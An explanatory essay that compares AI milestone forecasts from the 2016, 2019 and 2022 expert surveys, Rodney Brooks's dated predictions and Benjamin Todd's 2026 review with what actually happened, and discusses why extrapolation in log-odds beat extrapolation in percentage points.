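The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about human-level machines and about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of reaching each milestone. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared their answers with events up to 2023 and with the answers to a repeat survey in 2022. The table shows some of the milestones. The date for theorems comes from events after 2023.

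| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| transcribe varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
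| prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

Alexander counted six milestones that arrived earlier than the 2016 panel had predicted and six that arrived later. The others came within about a year of the forecast or were not yet due. Only the milestone for Angry Birds, a video game, fell outside the experts' 90 per cent confidence range. Alexander judged their sense of the pace "just right".

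That verdict depends on how the forecasts are averaged. By Alexander's account, the 2016 panel expected a poker win in 2019, the year a program called Pluribus beat top players. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got a forecast of mid-2021 for the same panel, two years after the actual win. They also count a milestone for Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published a program that beat the standard human scores, but Alexander's judges did not count it as met.

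The survey's answers were also inconsistent. Respondents asked to name a year gave image classification a 50 per cent chance by 2020, but those asked for its probability by 2026 also said 50 per cent.

The panel in the 2022 repeat of the survey expected nine milestones to take longer than they did, and none arrived on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. The organisers had reused the old list, which included feats that programs had already achieved. One was the poker win, which the panel still put five years in the future. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected the tasks to be achieved was almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

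Alexander's explanation is a version of Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. People may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. In that case, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between that and the zero years expected if nobody had changed their mind.

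On this account the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Respondents in both years put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, and AI first managed many of those tasks around 2022. The 2022 panel moved its dates later for most tasks, though respondents who had felt the field speed up since 2016 should have moved them earlier. The clearest exceptions were tasks that had seemed very remote. The date moved 14 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel, 24 years earlier for matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest, and 29 years earlier for proving publishable theorems.

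Even the revised date for theorems was too late. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The 2016 panel's date for theorems was forty years too late. Its forecast of 2051 for the Putnam contest was presumably too late as well, since research problems are harder. The grade of "just right" was fair in 2023 but no longer fit mathematics by 2026.

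### The same people, three years later

The new 2022 panel might have contained more cautious people. Zhang and colleagues had a better test because they could compare the same people's answers. In late 2019 they wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and they could match the answers of 49. In 2016 this group gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2062. By 2019, after the Transformer, BERT and GPT-2, the group had moved that date to 2076.

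With so few people, the change is not statistically significant, so it does not prove they had become more pessimistic. But it gives no sign that they had noticed a faster pace.

A new group of 296 conference authors, first approached in 2019, gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 from the 2016 answers recalculated in the same way. The new group also had an easier target, machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 group considered every task.

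By contrast, the 2019 respondents predicted earlier dates than the 2016 panel for 13 of 18 milestones, even though a milestone now counted only once somebody had achieved it in public. In 2016 it had been enough that a leading laboratory could do it within a year. The forecast for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the researchers suggest that progress with Transformers may explain the change. Respondents in 2019 may therefore already have expected more of language programs while leaving the date for human-level machines unchanged.

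Through the end of 2021, AI had not progressed faster than these forecasts predicted. The 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be reached by then. Zhang and colleagues counted two, a difference that could be due to chance, and Alexander's judges counted four. By either count, the large surprises began with the language models of 2022.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, six months after the Transformer paper, Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years. He promised to grade them every January until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives the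 full tables.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He also expected the popular press to report by 2020 that the deep-learning era was over. He counts the first prediction as correct because large language models took over in 2023 and the Transformer paper had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Language models are also deep networks, so they are hardly "beyond" deep learning.

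Brooks's predictions about robots were too hopeful. He had thought that a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but he had seen no such demonstration by January 2026. In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) graded seven predictions ahead of their dates. He declared it certain that before 2028 nobody would deploy such a delivery robot, or one that physically helps old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. That leaves 19 predictions open, five of them for things he does not expect before 2050, and he has dropped the long yearly tables.

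The format of the predictions favors him, because most give a "no earlier than" year and so fail only if something happens sooner. If he had added ten years to every date, his score would have been at least as good. He alone scores the predictions, though not always leniently. For example, when he predicted driverless taxis in fifty American cities, he meant truly driverless ones, but he now also counts taxis that remote staff can assist, which makes the prediction easier to refute.

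Brooks distinguishes the speed of research from the speed at which products spread and economies change, and says people wrongly assume that the two match. Most of his open predictions concern machines that must move around among people. His January 2026 verdict that AI was at "peak popular hype" is therefore compatible with the opposite verdict on forecasts about software.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

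In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, which were higher than most. He had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
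|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | most people: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in spring 2026 |
| share of work tasks done with AI help | most people: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

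AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In the December 2024 survey of conference authors, the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open problems chosen in 2000, in about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. He had given that a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

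The panel behind the One Hundred Year Study on AI, which reports every five years, similarly found that few people had predicted the state of AI even five years earlier (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

Todd's sample has a selection problem too. He scored mostly numbers such as test results and revenue, and tests over-represent tasks that a computer can check, where progress has been fastest. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Naam found that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had overestimated progress in research work inside OpenAI. The length of task that AI completes there 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario had projected. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast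 as in that scenario.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the most publicised claims by September, and only one, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. In the other four, forecasters had expected too much too soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. This happened at Anthropic by September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing. That fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

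### Extrapolating from the past pace

Todd says he missed partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older average. He often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend held. Expecting a return to the average usually works, and superforecasters are good at it, but it fails when the average itself has shifted. AI questions were already harder for forecasters. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users beat a simple formula based on past frequency by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI.

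Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is about as large as one from 10 to 20. Measured by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the first rise is 0.71 and the second 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 per cent is only 0.20.

The choice of scale made a large difference to forecasts of FrontierMath scores. The best score was about 2 per cent in November 2024 and 40 per cent at the end of 2025. Extending a straight line through the percentages gives about 66 per cent for September 2026. Extending one through the log odds, which rose from −3.9 to −0.4 in those thirteen months, gives +2.0, or 88 per cent. The actual score was 94 per cent, so the first forecast was about 28 points too low and the second about 6. This is only one test, examined afterwards.

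Extrapolating from a recent fast trend can also mislead. If speech recognition errors had kept falling at the rate that Makhoul and Schwartz reported in 1995, machines would have reached human accuracy in about 2009, seven years before Microsoft's program matched the transcribers.
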